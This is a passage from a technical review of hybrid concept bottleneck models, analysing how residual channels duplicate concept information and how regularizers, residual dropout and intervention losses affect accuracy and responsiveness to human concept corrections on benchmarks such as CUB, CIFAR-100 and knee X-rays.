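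### Penalties on the concept units themselves

Some methods use mutual information to limit what the concept units carry, which is a different problem from duplication. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, build on the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what predicts the label and discard everything else about the input. With $Z$ for the image features from which the network computes the concepts, they maximise

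$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C).$$

The last term penalises the information that the concept units $C$ carry about the input $X$. It is meant to stop the unit for "bone spur" from encoding other facts about the knee. Neither the formula nor their models include a residual.

They trained two versions, one with a direct estimate of $I(X;C)$ and one with a bound that replaces it with simpler terms. To test how corrections affect accuracy, they corrected random groups of concepts one after another and averaged the accuracy over all steps. On CUB, this average was 54% for a jointly trained CBM and about 65% with either version of the penalty. On AwA2, it was 85% for the CBM and about 92% with the penalty.

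The CUB averages are puzzling, though. Before any correction, the same kinds of model scored 71% without the penalty and 73% with it. An average below the starting accuracy means that corrections made predictions worse at some stage, yet Galliamov and colleagues describe steadily rising accuracy for the penalised models. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. Either way, the penalised CBM did better under correction than the plain one.

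It is also unclear whether the penalty works by compressing the input. Galliamov and colleagues found that their plain CBMs compressed the input more than the penalised ones did, and results across six values of $\beta$ were inconclusive. They attribute the greater compression to plain CBMs discarding useful information as well as irrelevant information, while the penalised models keep what predicts the label.

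In a hybrid CBM, such a penalty would not prevent the residual from copying the concepts. It might even encourage copying if $\beta$ is too large, because the concept units would lose information that the label predictor needs and could then get only from the residual.

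## Do smaller residuals and residual dropout prevent duplication?

Smaller residuals and residual dropout do not prevent duplication, but both can make corrections more effective without estimating how the residual depends on the concepts. A small residual has less room for copies of the concepts, though a few continuous units can still hold the entire concept set. Residual dropout removes the whole residual at random during training, so the label predictor has to learn to predict labels from the concepts alone. This mainly changes how much the predictor relies on the residual.

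### How many units are enough

On CIFAR-100, the residual has to supply the $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits that the superclass lacks. A binary unit holds at most one bit, so two units are too few and three are enough. The entire class takes 6.64 bits and would need seven units. Three binary units therefore leave little room for duplication. Since the class $Y$ determines the superclass $C$, the residual $R$ satisfies

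$$I(R;C) + I(R;Y\mid C) = I(R;Y) \le 3 .$$

If the residual supplies all 2.32 missing bits, it can share at most 0.68 of the superclass's 4.32 bits. But the bound limits only the total number of bits in the residual, so three units could instead use their full capacity to encode the superclass. The label loss does little to encourage this if the label predictor already receives the true superclass.

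The number of continuous units gives no such bound. A single number $r$ can take the value 1 for the first class, 2 for the second and so on up to 100. A linear layer can recover the class from $r$ by giving class $j$ the score $2jr - j^2$, which equals $r^2 - (r-j)^2$ and is therefore highest for the $j$ closest to $r$. One continuous dimension can thus repeat the superclass completely. Such a code is hard to learn, because neighbouring classes differ in score by only 1 while the weights go up to 200, so $r$ has to be very precise. This difficulty may make a small continuous residual copy less in practice.

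Adding noise would limit how much information each residual unit can carry. If a unit has a variance of at most 1 and the model adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the unit carries at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+1/\sigma^2)$ bits, which is 2.32 bits when $\sigma^2 = 1/24$. The unit's variance must be capped because the network could otherwise make the residual so large that the noise has almost no effect.

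### What happened as the residual grew

Zabounidis and colleagues trained their hybrids with continuous residuals of 1 to 64 dimensions, doubling the size each time, and compared them with a CBM without a residual. On CIFAR-100, accuracy after full correction peaked at about two dimensions for the unregularized and decorrelated residuals, then declined. With the mutual-information penalty, it kept rising as the residual grew.

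The similarity between the two dimensions and the 2.32 missing bits is a coincidence, because the units are continuous. A more likely explanation is that the first dimensions mostly supply what the superclass lacks, while additional ones make it easier to encode the whole class.

With complete concept sets, corrected accuracy was highest with no residual. On CUB and the knee X-rays, it fell steadily as the unregularized and decorrelated residuals grew, but largely held steady with iterative normalization or the mutual-information penalty. On noisy CUB, corrected accuracy rose with residual size for every method.

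The right size thus depends on how complete and reliable the concepts are, and a small residual also has a disadvantage when the concepts are incomplete. On CIFAR-100, the mutual-information penalty made larger residuals useful, so limiting their size would have lowered corrected accuracy somewhat. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* examines whether training that accounts for corrections can also keep those corrections effective as the residual grows.

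Madsen and colleagues tried removing a residual from their language models. Each internal state in these models is the sum of a known-concept part, an unknown part and this residual, which is whatever the other two parts don't reconstruct. Without the residual, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings for a passage, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing would give 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Removing the residual also made the measured contribution of the concept parts perfect, but Madsen and colleagues point out that this is true by construction. The unknown part remained and could still copy the known concepts.

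### A binary side channel

The counting argument does apply to the side channel in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), which consists of $L$ binary units. The network gives each unit a probability of being 1, and the label predictor receives values sampled from these probabilities. Gradients cannot pass through the sampling step, so training uses REINFORCE, an estimator that raises the probability of sampled values in proportion to how well they helped predict the label. As in semi-independent training, the label predictor learns from true concepts.

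They tested the model on CUB and on hospital records of 17,289 patients. The label in the hospital data is an early warning score from 0 to 15, and the 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", fall into five groups, one for each vital sign. To make the concept sets incomplete, they trained models on only some of the groups. They gave the side channel 20 binary units for the hospital data and 100 for CUB, because larger side channels did not significantly improve accuracy.

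These sizes are far too large to prevent duplication. Encoding one of 16 possible scores takes at most 4 bits, and encoding one of 200 species takes 7.64, so the side channels could hold the complete label 5 and 13 times, respectively.

Corrections nevertheless worked well. On the hospital data, hybrids trained on any number of concept groups benefited from corrections exactly as much as a model trained on all groups without a side channel. On CUB, corrections were less effective when the model was trained on only one or two groups, but they soon caught up as the number of groups grew. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel is fully compatible with corrections, contrary to Koh and colleagues' concern.

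That conclusion is plausible for these models, but a gain from corrections cannot rule out duplication, as the unregularized hybrid on CUB showed.

Havasi and colleagues' second argument does not rule out duplication. They trained a small network to estimate the side channel from the concepts alone, then predicted the label with this estimate in place of the real side channel. Accuracy was the same as for a model without a side channel, and they infer that the side channel holds exactly the information missing from the concepts. But a side channel that also copied the concepts would give the same result, because the small network could reproduce the copies from the concepts and would lose only the missing information.

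Binary sampling also slows training when the network is small. On the hospital data, one pass through the training set took 309 seconds with the side channel and 173 without it. On CUB, where the image network accounts for most of the computation, the difference was half a second.

### Residual dropout

In residual dropout, each training step removes the whole residual with probability $p$ and replaces it with a fixed value $r_0$, usually zero. The expected label loss is

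$$(1-p)\,L_y\big(f(c,r),y\big) + p\,L_y\big(f(c,r_0),y\big).$$

The second term is the loss of a predictor that uses only the concepts. In the earlier example, one concept decides the label, the correct logit is +2 or −2, and the residual holds three copies of the concept. The concept has weight $w$, and each copy has an equal share of the remaining $4-w$. With the residual present, the logit is correct for every $w$. If dropout replaces each copy with its average of ½, the logit shrinks to $+w/2$ or $-w/2$.

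Take the squared error of the logit as the label loss, and let weight decay add 0.01 times the sum of squared weights. The total is then

$$p\,\big(2-\tfrac{w}{2}\big)^2 + 0.01\left(w^2 + \frac{(4-w)^2}{3}\right),$$

and the best weight on the concept is $w = (2p + 0.027)/(0.5p + 0.027)$. The last two columns of the table show what happens when a user changes the concept from a mistaken 0 to 1 while the copies stay at 0.

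| Dropout probability | Weight on concept | Weight on each copy | Logit after correction | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.84 | −0.53 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 0.35 | +0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 0.10 | +1.71 | 0.85 |

Removing the residual in a tenth of the training steps is enough to make correcting the concept flip the label. But the residual holds the same three copies of the concept in every row, and they share as much information with it as before.

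The example uses a linear label predictor, which must give the concept the same weight whether or not the residual is present. A predictor with hidden layers can learn to rely on the residual when it is present and on the concepts when it is missing. Both terms of the loss are then as low as possible, yet correcting the concepts has no effect while the residual is present. Dropout therefore guarantees less when the label predictor has hidden layers.

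To train the model to predict from the concepts, dropout must remove the entire residual at once. Ordinary dropout removes units independently. If each of three copies of a concept is dropped with probability ½, all three are missing only an eighth of the time, and a residual with 64 units almost never disappears completely. Ordinary dropout even makes it an advantage to spread copies over many units, since some nearly always survive. If it also applies to the concept units, a copy in the residual is a useful backup.

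### CREAM

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses residual dropout in a design called CREAM (Concept REAsoning Model). The designer first draws a graph of which concepts may influence which classes. For example, in a dataset of clothing images, "tops" may influence "T-shirt" and "pullover" but not "trouser". Masks then remove every connection that the graph does not include. A fixed image network supplies the features, and a learned linear layer splits them into a part for the concepts and a part for the side channel.

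The side channel outputs one number per class, and each number connects only to its own class. This restricts how the residual can influence the label but hardly limits the information it can carry, since one number per class is enough to encode the class.

The experiments used two versions of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. The first version has eight basic concepts, which are incomplete, and the second adds three concepts about seasons to complete them. The other two tasks were recognising bird species in CUB with 112 concepts and using seven facial attributes to predict whether a face in CelebA is smiling. The table gives task accuracy.

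| Model | FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | FashionMNIST, 11 concepts | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 60.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network | 92.7% | 92.7% | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| CBM | 91.2% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 79.3% |
| CBM with side channel | 91.0% | 92.2% | 74.4% | 79.6% |
| CREAM without side channel | 57.1% | 92.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| CREAM | 92.4% | 92.4% | 72.9% | 80.9% |

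The side channel helps CREAM most on the incomplete version of FashionMNIST, where it raises accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%. It makes much less difference to the plain CBM, which already scores 91.2% without it, even though the true concepts allow only 60% accuracy. The CBM's concept units evidently carry extra information about the class, and its accuracy drops to the level of the true concepts when someone corrects those units. CREAM's graph prevents this extra information from passing through the concept units, so it has to go through the side channel.

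CREAM's accuracy generally rose as more concepts were corrected. On CelebA, it matched the accuracy of the classifier with true concepts once all seven attributes were correct. On the complete version of FashionMNIST, models with more dropout gained more from each correction.

To choose the dropout probability, the paper measures concept channel importance (CCI), the concepts' share of the model's total predictive power. Each channel's contribution is the average of the gain from using it alone and the gain from adding it to the other channel. If predictive power is measured in bits of information about the label, one can calculate the ideal CCI for CIFAR-100.

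- If the residual holds only the position within the superclass, the concepts contribute 4.32 bits whether or not the residual is already there. The CCI is $4.32/6.64 = 0.65$.
- If the residual holds the entire class, the concepts contribute 4.32 bits on their own but nothing once the residual is there. Their average is 2.16 bits, and the CCI is 0.33.

The paper requires a CCI above 0.5, which would accept the first residual and reject the second. The threshold is less suitable for a very incomplete concept set. If the concepts supplied only 2 of the 6.64 bits, a residual with no duplication would have a CCI of 0.30, and enforcing the threshold would discard information the label predictor needs. The paper also recommends training a classifier on the true concepts to find out how complete they are.

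Models with almost no dropout fell below the threshold, and complete concept sets needed less dropout than incomplete ones. More dropout slightly lowered task accuracy when the concepts were complete. When they were incomplete, accuracy still matched that of an ordinary network, even with dropout close to 1. The paper calls this surprising, but the expected loss suggests a reason. As long as $p$ is below 1, some training steps include the residual, and in those steps the label loss is still lower if the residual supplies everything the concepts lack.

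The best evidence on what CREAM's side channel contains is the variance of its units. On the incomplete version of FashionMNIST, the units for "T-shirt", "shirt" and "ankle boot", which the concepts cannot identify, varied a lot between images, while those for "trouser" and "dress", which the concepts do identify, were nearly constant. So the side channel did not copy everything, but it may have copied some of the concepts. For example, a unit that is high for T-shirts and low for shoes repeats part of the concept "tops" while supplying the missing detail.

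### Penalising reliance on the residual

Dropout never compares the model's predictions with and without the residual. Debot and Marra add a penalty that does, based on the two modes behind their Sidechannel Independence Score, which is the share of cases where removing the residual leaves the prediction unchanged. Write $P$ for the predicted label probabilities with the residual and $\bar P$ for those with a fixed replacement. The loss becomes

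$$L_y + \lambda L_c + \beta\, D(P \,\|\, \bar P),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The replacement is a vector that the model learns during training.

They tested values of $\beta$ from 0 to 5 on CelebA, where the attributes are incomplete for the chosen labels, and on pairs of handwritten digits, where the two digits fully determine the sum. With complete concepts and a neural network as label predictor, the penalised models were highly accurate and barely used the residual. A linear label predictor cannot compute the sum correctly from the digits, so models that used one were either accurate but dependent on the residual, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

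On CelebA, the most accurate linear hybrid scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. For predicting whether a person is young, the penalised model's large weights were on concepts such as grey hair, while many of the other model's largest weights were on unnamed residual units. Penalised models also gained more from corrections. Debot and Marra compared the most accurate configurations, so the small loss of accuracy is not typical of every $\beta$, and stronger penalties can reduce accuracy more.

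Residual dropout also raised the independence score on CelebA, but less than the penalty did, and only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. This is what one would expect from the two losses. When the concepts are incomplete, a model can predict as well as possible both with and without the residual and still give different answers. The dropout loss cannot go any lower at that point, but the penalty keeps pushing the two predictions together.

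To see what the penalty discourages, suppose the superclass in CIFAR-100 is exact, so the best prediction without the residual gives each of its five classes a probability of 20%. With the residual, the model gives the right class a probability $q$ and divides the rest equally among the other four. If $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best $q$ is 0.58 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.32 for $\beta = 5$. As $\beta$ rises, the model becomes less confident, but its accuracy stays at 100% because the right class is still the most likely. If $D$ is instead the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities), the best $q$ for $\beta = 5$ is 0.20, so the residual no longer helps.

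These numbers are the same whether the residual holds only the position within the superclass or the entire class. The penalty applies to the 2.32 bits of new information because they change the prediction. The 4.32 copied bits don't add to the penalty, since the concepts already identify the superclass. When the concepts are incomplete, the penalty can therefore suppress useful information in the residual without removing the copies.

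### Copies that remain

Debot and Marra acknowledge that their method does not separate the residual from the concepts. They argue that it does not need to, because what the residual encodes makes no difference if the label predictor uses only the concepts. This holds for a linear label predictor that gives the residual no weight. But a high independence score is not enough to show that the predictor ignores copies of the concepts in the residual.

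In the example with three copies and equal weights, the model predicts the label with 88% confidence. Replacing the copies with their averages lowers this to 62% but never changes the predicted label, so the independence score is 100%. Yet correcting the concept does not flip the label. The penalty is stricter than the score here because it also responds to the change in confidence.

The penalty can also miss duplication if the label predictor is flexible. Such a predictor can use the copies in the residual when the residual is present and the concepts themselves when it is absent. Its probabilities are then the same in both modes, so the penalty is zero, but correcting a concept while the residual is present doesn't change the prediction. A random-concept test would reveal the problem, because the model would keep predicting the original label.

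Unused copies can also become a problem later if someone retrains the label predictor without dropout or the penalty, because the label loss and weight decay can move weight back onto them. Removing the residual after a correction avoids the conflict between the new concept value and the old copies, and a model trained with dropout has already learned to predict without the residual. On CIFAR-100, however, this would limit accuracy to 20%, because it removes the position within the superclass as well as the copies.

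## How do the regularizers compare on the same data, and what does each cost in accuracy?

For hybrid classifiers, only the 2023 benchmark by Zabounidis and colleagues compares decorrelation, iterative normalization and a mutual-information penalty. The mutual-information penalty made the label depend most on the concepts. It did not reduce task accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it lowered accuracy by three points on each version of CUB and by five on the knee X-rays. The other two methods barely reduced accuracy, but they had much less effect on how strongly the label depended on the concepts.

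### The experiment

The benchmark compares a CBM without a residual, a hybrid with an unregularized residual, and a hybrid for each of the three regularizers. All of them start from a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The label predictor is linear except on the knee X-rays. The hybrids use semi-independent training and the CBM uses independent training, so every label predictor learns from true concepts.

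The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. "Corrected" means all concepts have their true values. The last two columns are the random-concept and random-residual tests.

| Dataset | Model | Task accuracy | Corrected | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (incomplete) | CBM | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| | Unregularized | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| | Decorrelation | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
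| | Iterative normalization | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| | Mutual information | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| Noisy CUB (incomplete) | CBM | 47 | 37 | 2 | – |
| | Unregularized | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
| | Decorrelation | 76 | 77 | 72 | 2 |
| | Iterative normalization | 77 | 79 | 74 | 2 |
| | Mutual information | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |
| CUB (complete) | CBM | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| | Unregularized | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| | Decorrelation | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
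| | Iterative normalization | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| | Mutual information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| OAI knees (complete) | CBM | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| | Unregularized | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| | Decorrelation | 72 | 82 | 56 | 57 |
| | Iterative normalization | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
| | Mutual information | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

### Responsiveness on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, only the mutual-information penalty made the predicted label depend heavily on the superclass. When given another image's superclass, the penalized hybrid fell to 8% accuracy, while the other three hybrids still scored 59%, one point below their normal accuracy. The penalized hybrid also gained the most from being given the true superclass, rising by 23 points, compared with 12 for the unregularized hybrid.

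A small example suggests why decorrelation made no difference here. Suppose there are two superclasses with two classes each, and the residual has two dimensions. The classes in the first superclass have residuals (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those in the second have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The residuals average to zero within each superclass, so neither dimension covaries with the superclass. But a linear label predictor can still identify the class from the residual alone, by using each class's residual as the weights for that class.

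The same trick works with 20 superclasses, because zero covariance only requires every superclass to have the same average residual. If a residual dimension has one fixed value per class, its 100 values can vary in 99 independent ways, ignoring an overall constant, and this requirement removes 19 of them. On CUB, which has 200 classes, the 112 concepts can remove up to 112 of 199. Linear methods therefore restrict the residual more on CUB, which may be why they lowered accuracy with random concepts there from 75% to about 60%.

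Iterative normalization made corrections on CIFAR-100 less effective, at 68% compared with 72% for the unregularized hybrid. This is possibly because the layer mixes concept estimates into the residual units, and a correction made after the layer does not change the estimates already mixed in.

The mutual-information penalty did not remove all duplication either. The CBM scored 20% with the true superclass and 11% with its own estimates, so those estimates were right about 55% of the time. The penalised hybrid scored 60%. If it estimated the superclass equally well, it could not have scored above 55% with a residual that held only the class's position within the superclass, because a wrong superclass rules out the right class.

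So either the hybrid estimated the superclass better than the CBM did, or its residual also helped to identify the superclass. Better estimates are possible because the label loss can improve the shared image features through the residual. But the residual still seems to duplicate some concept information, because the hybrid scored 8% on the random-concept test, where a residual with only the position would score at most 5%.

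### Responsiveness with complete concept sets

On complete CUB, the mutual-information penalty reduced the label predictor's reliance on the residual but left much of it in place. With random concepts, the penalised hybrid still reached 19% accuracy, compared with 2% for the CBM, and replacing the residual cut the hybrid's accuracy from 76% to 44%.

The penalised hybrid came much closer to the CBM on the knee X-rays. It scored 67% before correction, 94% after correction and 40% with random concepts, each within two points of the CBM. With an arbitrary residual, its accuracy fell by only one point, so the residual had little effect. That is the right outcome when the concepts are complete, but it also means that the hybrid had no advantage over the simpler CBM.

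On this dataset, iterative normalization raised task accuracy after correction from 78% to 90% and lowered it by only one point before correction. The mutual-information penalty reached 94% after correction, but its accuracy before correction was four points lower than with iterative normalization. Decorrelation reached only 82% after correction.

### Why the penalty costs accuracy

When the concept set is complete, the residual can help only by giving a second estimate of the concepts, so a regularizer that works should lower task accuracy somewhat. On CUB, the unregularized residual raised accuracy from the CBM's 75% to 79%. Removing all duplication should lower it by about four points, back to the CBM's level, and the mutual-information penalty lowered it by three points.

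By the same reasoning, the penalty should lower accuracy on the knee X-rays by three points, from 72% to the CBM's 69%. The penalised hybrid lost five points, which put it below the CBM. The two extra points may be chance variation between training runs, or the penalty may have interfered with learning in some other way.

This also makes the other methods' small accuracy losses less impressive. Decorrelation matched the unregularized hybrid's task accuracy on all four datasets, and iterative normalization stayed within one point of it. On complete concept sets, they probably kept the hybrid's extra accuracy over the CBM because they left much of the residual's second reading of the concepts in place. But the hybrids may also have estimated the concepts better than the CBM, and the benchmark's main results don't include concept accuracy, so this isn't certain.

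CIFAR-100 is different because the residual can stop repeating the superclass and still supply information that the superclass lacks. All four hybrids scored 60% accuracy, so the mutual-information penalty made the model more responsive without measurably lowering its accuracy.

### How often would users have to make corrections?

Better responsiveness to concept corrections can make up for lower task accuracy, but only if someone corrects the concepts. Suppose a user corrects every concept in a randomly chosen share $q$ of cases and none in the other cases. On the knee X-rays, the expected accuracy in percent is $67 + 27q$ with the mutual-information penalty and $71 + 19q$ with iterative normalization. The two are equal at $q = 0.5$, so the penalty gives higher accuracy only if the user corrects more than half of the cases.

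The table shows the results of this calculation for the benchmark's averages. Each entry is the share of cases a user must correct before the mutual-information penalty gives the higher accuracy.

| Alternative | CIFAR-100 | Noisy CUB | CUB | OAI knees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized | Any | Never | 50% | 24% |
| Decorrelation | Any | Never | 60% | 29% |
| Iterative normalization | Any | Never | Never | 50% |

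These thresholds are rough because the accuracies are rounded to whole points. They may also be too high for a user who concentrates on doubtful cases, where a correction is more likely to change the answer.

A CBM without a residual is also an option when the concepts are complete. On the knee X-rays, it beat the penalised hybrid by two points both with and without corrections. On CUB, it was one point behind without corrections but was more accurate once a user corrected more than a quarter of cases. The penalty is therefore most useful when the concept set is incomplete, as in CIFAR-100, where a CBM without a residual is too inaccurate to use.

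On CUB, the mutual-information penalty was no more accurate than iterative normalization after correction, but it made the label depend much more on the concepts. Expected accuracy does not measure this dependence. Someone who reads the concepts as an explanation of the prediction, or changes one to see what the model would predict for a different bird, has a reason to prefer the penalty even at the same accuracy.

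### Noisy concepts

On noisy CUB, the mutual-information penalty lowered task accuracy from 76%, the result without a regularizer, to 73%. Corrections raised it to 75%, compared with 77% for the unregularized hybrid. This two-point gain was no larger than the gain from corrections with iterative normalization.

The penalised label predictor did rely more on the concepts, since random concept values lowered its accuracy from 73% to 54%. But a "correction" in this test replaces the model's estimate with a crowdworker's annotation of a single photograph, which may be wrong or may describe a part of the bird that is hard to see. These corrections lowered the CBM's accuracy by ten points. A network that has learned from many photographs of a species averages out some of the annotators' errors, so its estimates can be more useful than the annotations.

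In this situation, it helps if the residual carries its own information about the bird. The penalty discourages the residual from carrying anything the annotations also indicate, even if the residual would carry it more accurately. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that disentanglement (separating the residual from the concepts) only hurts performance here, because the label predictor has to use incorrect concepts. Their figures support this for the mutual-information penalty but not for regularizers in general. Decorrelation matched the unregularized hybrid before and after correction, and iterative normalization scored highest both times, though by only one or two points.

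### Do the best methods match the baseline?

Zabounidis and colleagues state that, with complete concept sets, the best regularized hybrids meet baseline performance on every dataset. If the baseline is the CBM's task accuracy, the claim holds for decorrelation and iterative normalization, which beat the CBM by two to four points. The mutual-information penalty beat the CBM by one point on CUB but fell two points short on the knee X-rays. If the baseline is the unregularized hybrid, decorrelation matched it on both datasets, while the mutual-information penalty matched it on neither.

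The statement therefore holds only if "best" means best in task accuracy. In their conclusion, they also call the mutual-information penalty the most effective method against duplication, but it does not meet the standard on every dataset. A reader who combines the two statements could wrongly infer that the most effective regularizer does not reduce accuracy.

Equal task accuracy doesn't show that the methods dealt with duplication, though the paper also treats it as a sign that they did. The unregularized hybrid exceeded the CBM's task accuracy too, even though its label predictions barely depended on the concepts.

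According to the paper, iterative normalization and the mutual-information penalty similarly come within a couple of percent of the CBM in corrected accuracy. This claim is closer to the truth. Both were three points behind the CBM on CUB. On the knee X-rays, the mutual-information penalty was two points behind and iterative normalization was six.

### The 2026 results

Zabounidis and colleagues revisited the question in a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, this time with five datasets. They report in the abstract that a mutual-information penalty restored responsiveness "without sacrificing predictive performance", but they give no figures there and do not name the baseline model.

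For an incomplete concept set, the claim agrees with the earlier result on CIFAR-100, where task accuracy stayed at 60%. For a complete set, the claim is plausible if the standard of comparison is a CBM, since a hybrid without duplication should be about as accurate as a CBM. Matching an unregularized hybrid would be more surprising, because the penalty is supposed to remove the second reading of the concepts that gives that hybrid its advantage. It could still happen if the concept estimates improved enough to make up for the loss.

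The new paper's seven authors include all six from the 2023 benchmark, so it is not an independent replication. Zabounidis presented the same five datasets and the same claim about predictive performance in a thesis talk at Carnegie Mellon University, *Enhancing Concept-Based Decision Making in AI Models with Disentanglement*.

### How reliable is the comparison?

Three training runs per model are enough to establish the largest differences but not the losses in accuracy. If accuracy has the same standard deviation of $s$ points across runs for each of two models, the difference between their three-run averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/3}$. With four degrees of freedom, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about $2.27s$.

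| Difference | Size in points | Significant if $s$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy on CUB, unregularized and mutual information | 3 | 1.3 |
| Task accuracy on OAI, unregularized and mutual information | 5 | 2.2 |
| Corrected accuracy on CIFAR-100, unregularized and mutual information | 11 | 4.9 |
| Random concepts on CUB, iterative normalization and mutual information | 41 | 18 |

Variation between runs might explain the accuracy losses of three and five points, but it is very unlikely to explain the 41-point difference. Zabounidis and colleagues plot standard deviations for the three behavioural tests but not for task accuracy, so readers can't compare the losses with the variation between runs. Rounding adds further uncertainty, since a reported difference of three points could be anything from two to four.

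The comparison also depends on the strength of each method. A weight sets it for the decorrelation loss and the mutual-information penalty, and the number of iterations sets it for iterative normalization. The benchmark varied the size of the residual, but the main results show only one strength per method, and the main text does not give the penalty weights. A lighter mutual-information penalty might have reduced accuracy less on the knee X-rays and still made corrections work, while a heavier decorrelation loss might have had a larger effect on CUB. Training each regularizer at several strengths and plotting task accuracy against accuracy with random concepts would separate the effect of the method from the effect of its setting.

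The main table does not give the residual's size either. The text discusses the largest residuals when comparing corrected accuracy with the CBM, which suggests that the table uses them too. If so, the table shows the unregularized hybrid at its lowest corrected accuracy on complete concept sets, since that accuracy fell as the residual grew.

The table is also limited to the case where someone corrects every concept. On CUB, this means supplying 112 values for one photograph, and a model's accuracy could rise substantially when all of them are corrected but barely change after the first five. Espinosa Zarlenga defines responsiveness by whether accuracy rises as users correct more concepts, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* measures it that way, correcting a growing share of randomly chosen concepts. The three regularizers may rank differently on that measure.

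Zabounidis and colleagues released the benchmark as a preprint in November 2023, and no other group appears to have repeated it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, by different researchers, uses CUB and AwA2, but its comparison models are a CBM with yes-or-no concepts, a stochastic CBM, a concept embedding model and an ordinary network. None of them has a residual trained with decorrelation, iterative normalization or a mutual-information penalty.

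## Can training on corrected concepts keep the model responsive without removing the duplication?

Training on corrected concepts can make a hybrid CBM respond to corrections without a loss term that penalises what the residual contains. Espinosa Zarlenga showed this on bird photographs in 2026 and reports no loss of task accuracy. But he did not measure how much the residual still copies the concepts. Later work found that predictions can get worse while a user has corrected only some of the concepts.

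### The intervention loss

Write $\hat c$ for the concept estimates, $c$ for the true concepts and $r$ for the residual. The intervention loss is the label loss after all concepts have received their true values. Training minimises

$$L_y\big(f(\hat c, r),y\big) + \lambda_c L_c(\hat c, c) + \lambda_{\text{int}}\, L_y\big(f(c, r),y\big).$$

Only the label predictor $f$ has to run a second time, so the extra computation is small. Espinosa Zarlenga measured a 10% increase in training time for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a mixture of two vectors.

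The last term rewards a label predictor that reads the concept units, but only in training cases where the residual is wrong about a concept. In the earlier example with three copies, the concept has weight $w$ and the copies share the remaining $4-w$ equally. The ordinary label loss is the same for every $w$, because the estimate and its copies always agree. Suppose they are all wrong in a share $e$ of the training cases. The intervention loss replaces the estimate with the truth, which now conflicts with the copies, and the logit misses its target by $4-w$. With a squared error on the logit and the same weight decay as before, the part of the total that depends on $w$ is

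$$\lambda_{\text{int}}\,e\,(4-w)^2 + 0.01\left(w^2 + \frac{(4-w)^2}{3}\right).$$

The table shows the best $w$ for $\lambda_{\text{int}}=1$. The last two columns show the probability of "yes" after a user corrects the concept from 0 to 1.

| Training cases with wrong copies | Weight on concept | Weight on each copy | Probability of "yes" | Same, with $\lambda_{\text{int}}=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
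| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 2.29 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 3.65 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The residual holds the same three copies in every row. If the copies are wrong in 1% of the training cases, the intervention loss shifts enough weight to the concept for a correction to work, but if they are never wrong in training, the loss has no effect, however heavily it is weighted.

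### Correcting concepts at random

An older method, RandInt, corrects a random selection of concepts during training. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced it along with the architecture of the same name. At each training step, every concept independently receives its true value with probability $p$ and otherwise keeps the model's estimate. When a concept receives its true value, the label loss updates only the vector that matches that value.

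With a single concept, the expected label loss is $(1-p)$ times the loss using the estimated concept plus $p$ times the loss using the true concept. At the usual $p=0.25$, this has the same effect as adding an intervention loss with a weight of one third. RandInt therefore also rewards a label predictor that follows the concept when the residual contradicts it, and Espinosa Zarlenga regards it as an implicit form of the intervention loss.

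With many concepts, RandInt and the intervention loss train on different inputs. For 22 concepts, RandInt corrects 5.5 on average and has about a 6 in 100 trillion chance of correcting all 22 at once, whereas the intervention loss always corrects all of them. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that adding RandInt to hybrid CBMs in the 2022 experiments did not make them responsive while preserving their accuracy, which the intervention loss later did.

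In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) object that RandInt penalises a wrong label equally no matter how many concepts it has corrected, so the model has no particular incentive to improve as more are corrected. They also object that it treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, although a user would start with the most useful ones.

Their alternative trains a second network to choose which concept to correct next. This network learns to imitate a rule that uses the true label and always picks the concept whose correction most raises that label's probability. After $T$ corrections, the label loss is

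$$\frac{L_{\text{before}} + \gamma^T L_{\text{after}}}{1+\gamma^T}, \qquad \gamma \ge 1.$$

With $\gamma=1.1$, for example, the loss after the corrections gets 52% of the weight for one correction and 72% for ten. The formula still averages the two losses without comparing them, so there is no separate penalty for a correction that makes the prediction worse.

### The simplicity argument

The example above assumed that the residual keeps its copies of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga suspects that a strong intervention loss also discourages the network from making them. His argument relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simpler functions when several fit the data equally well.

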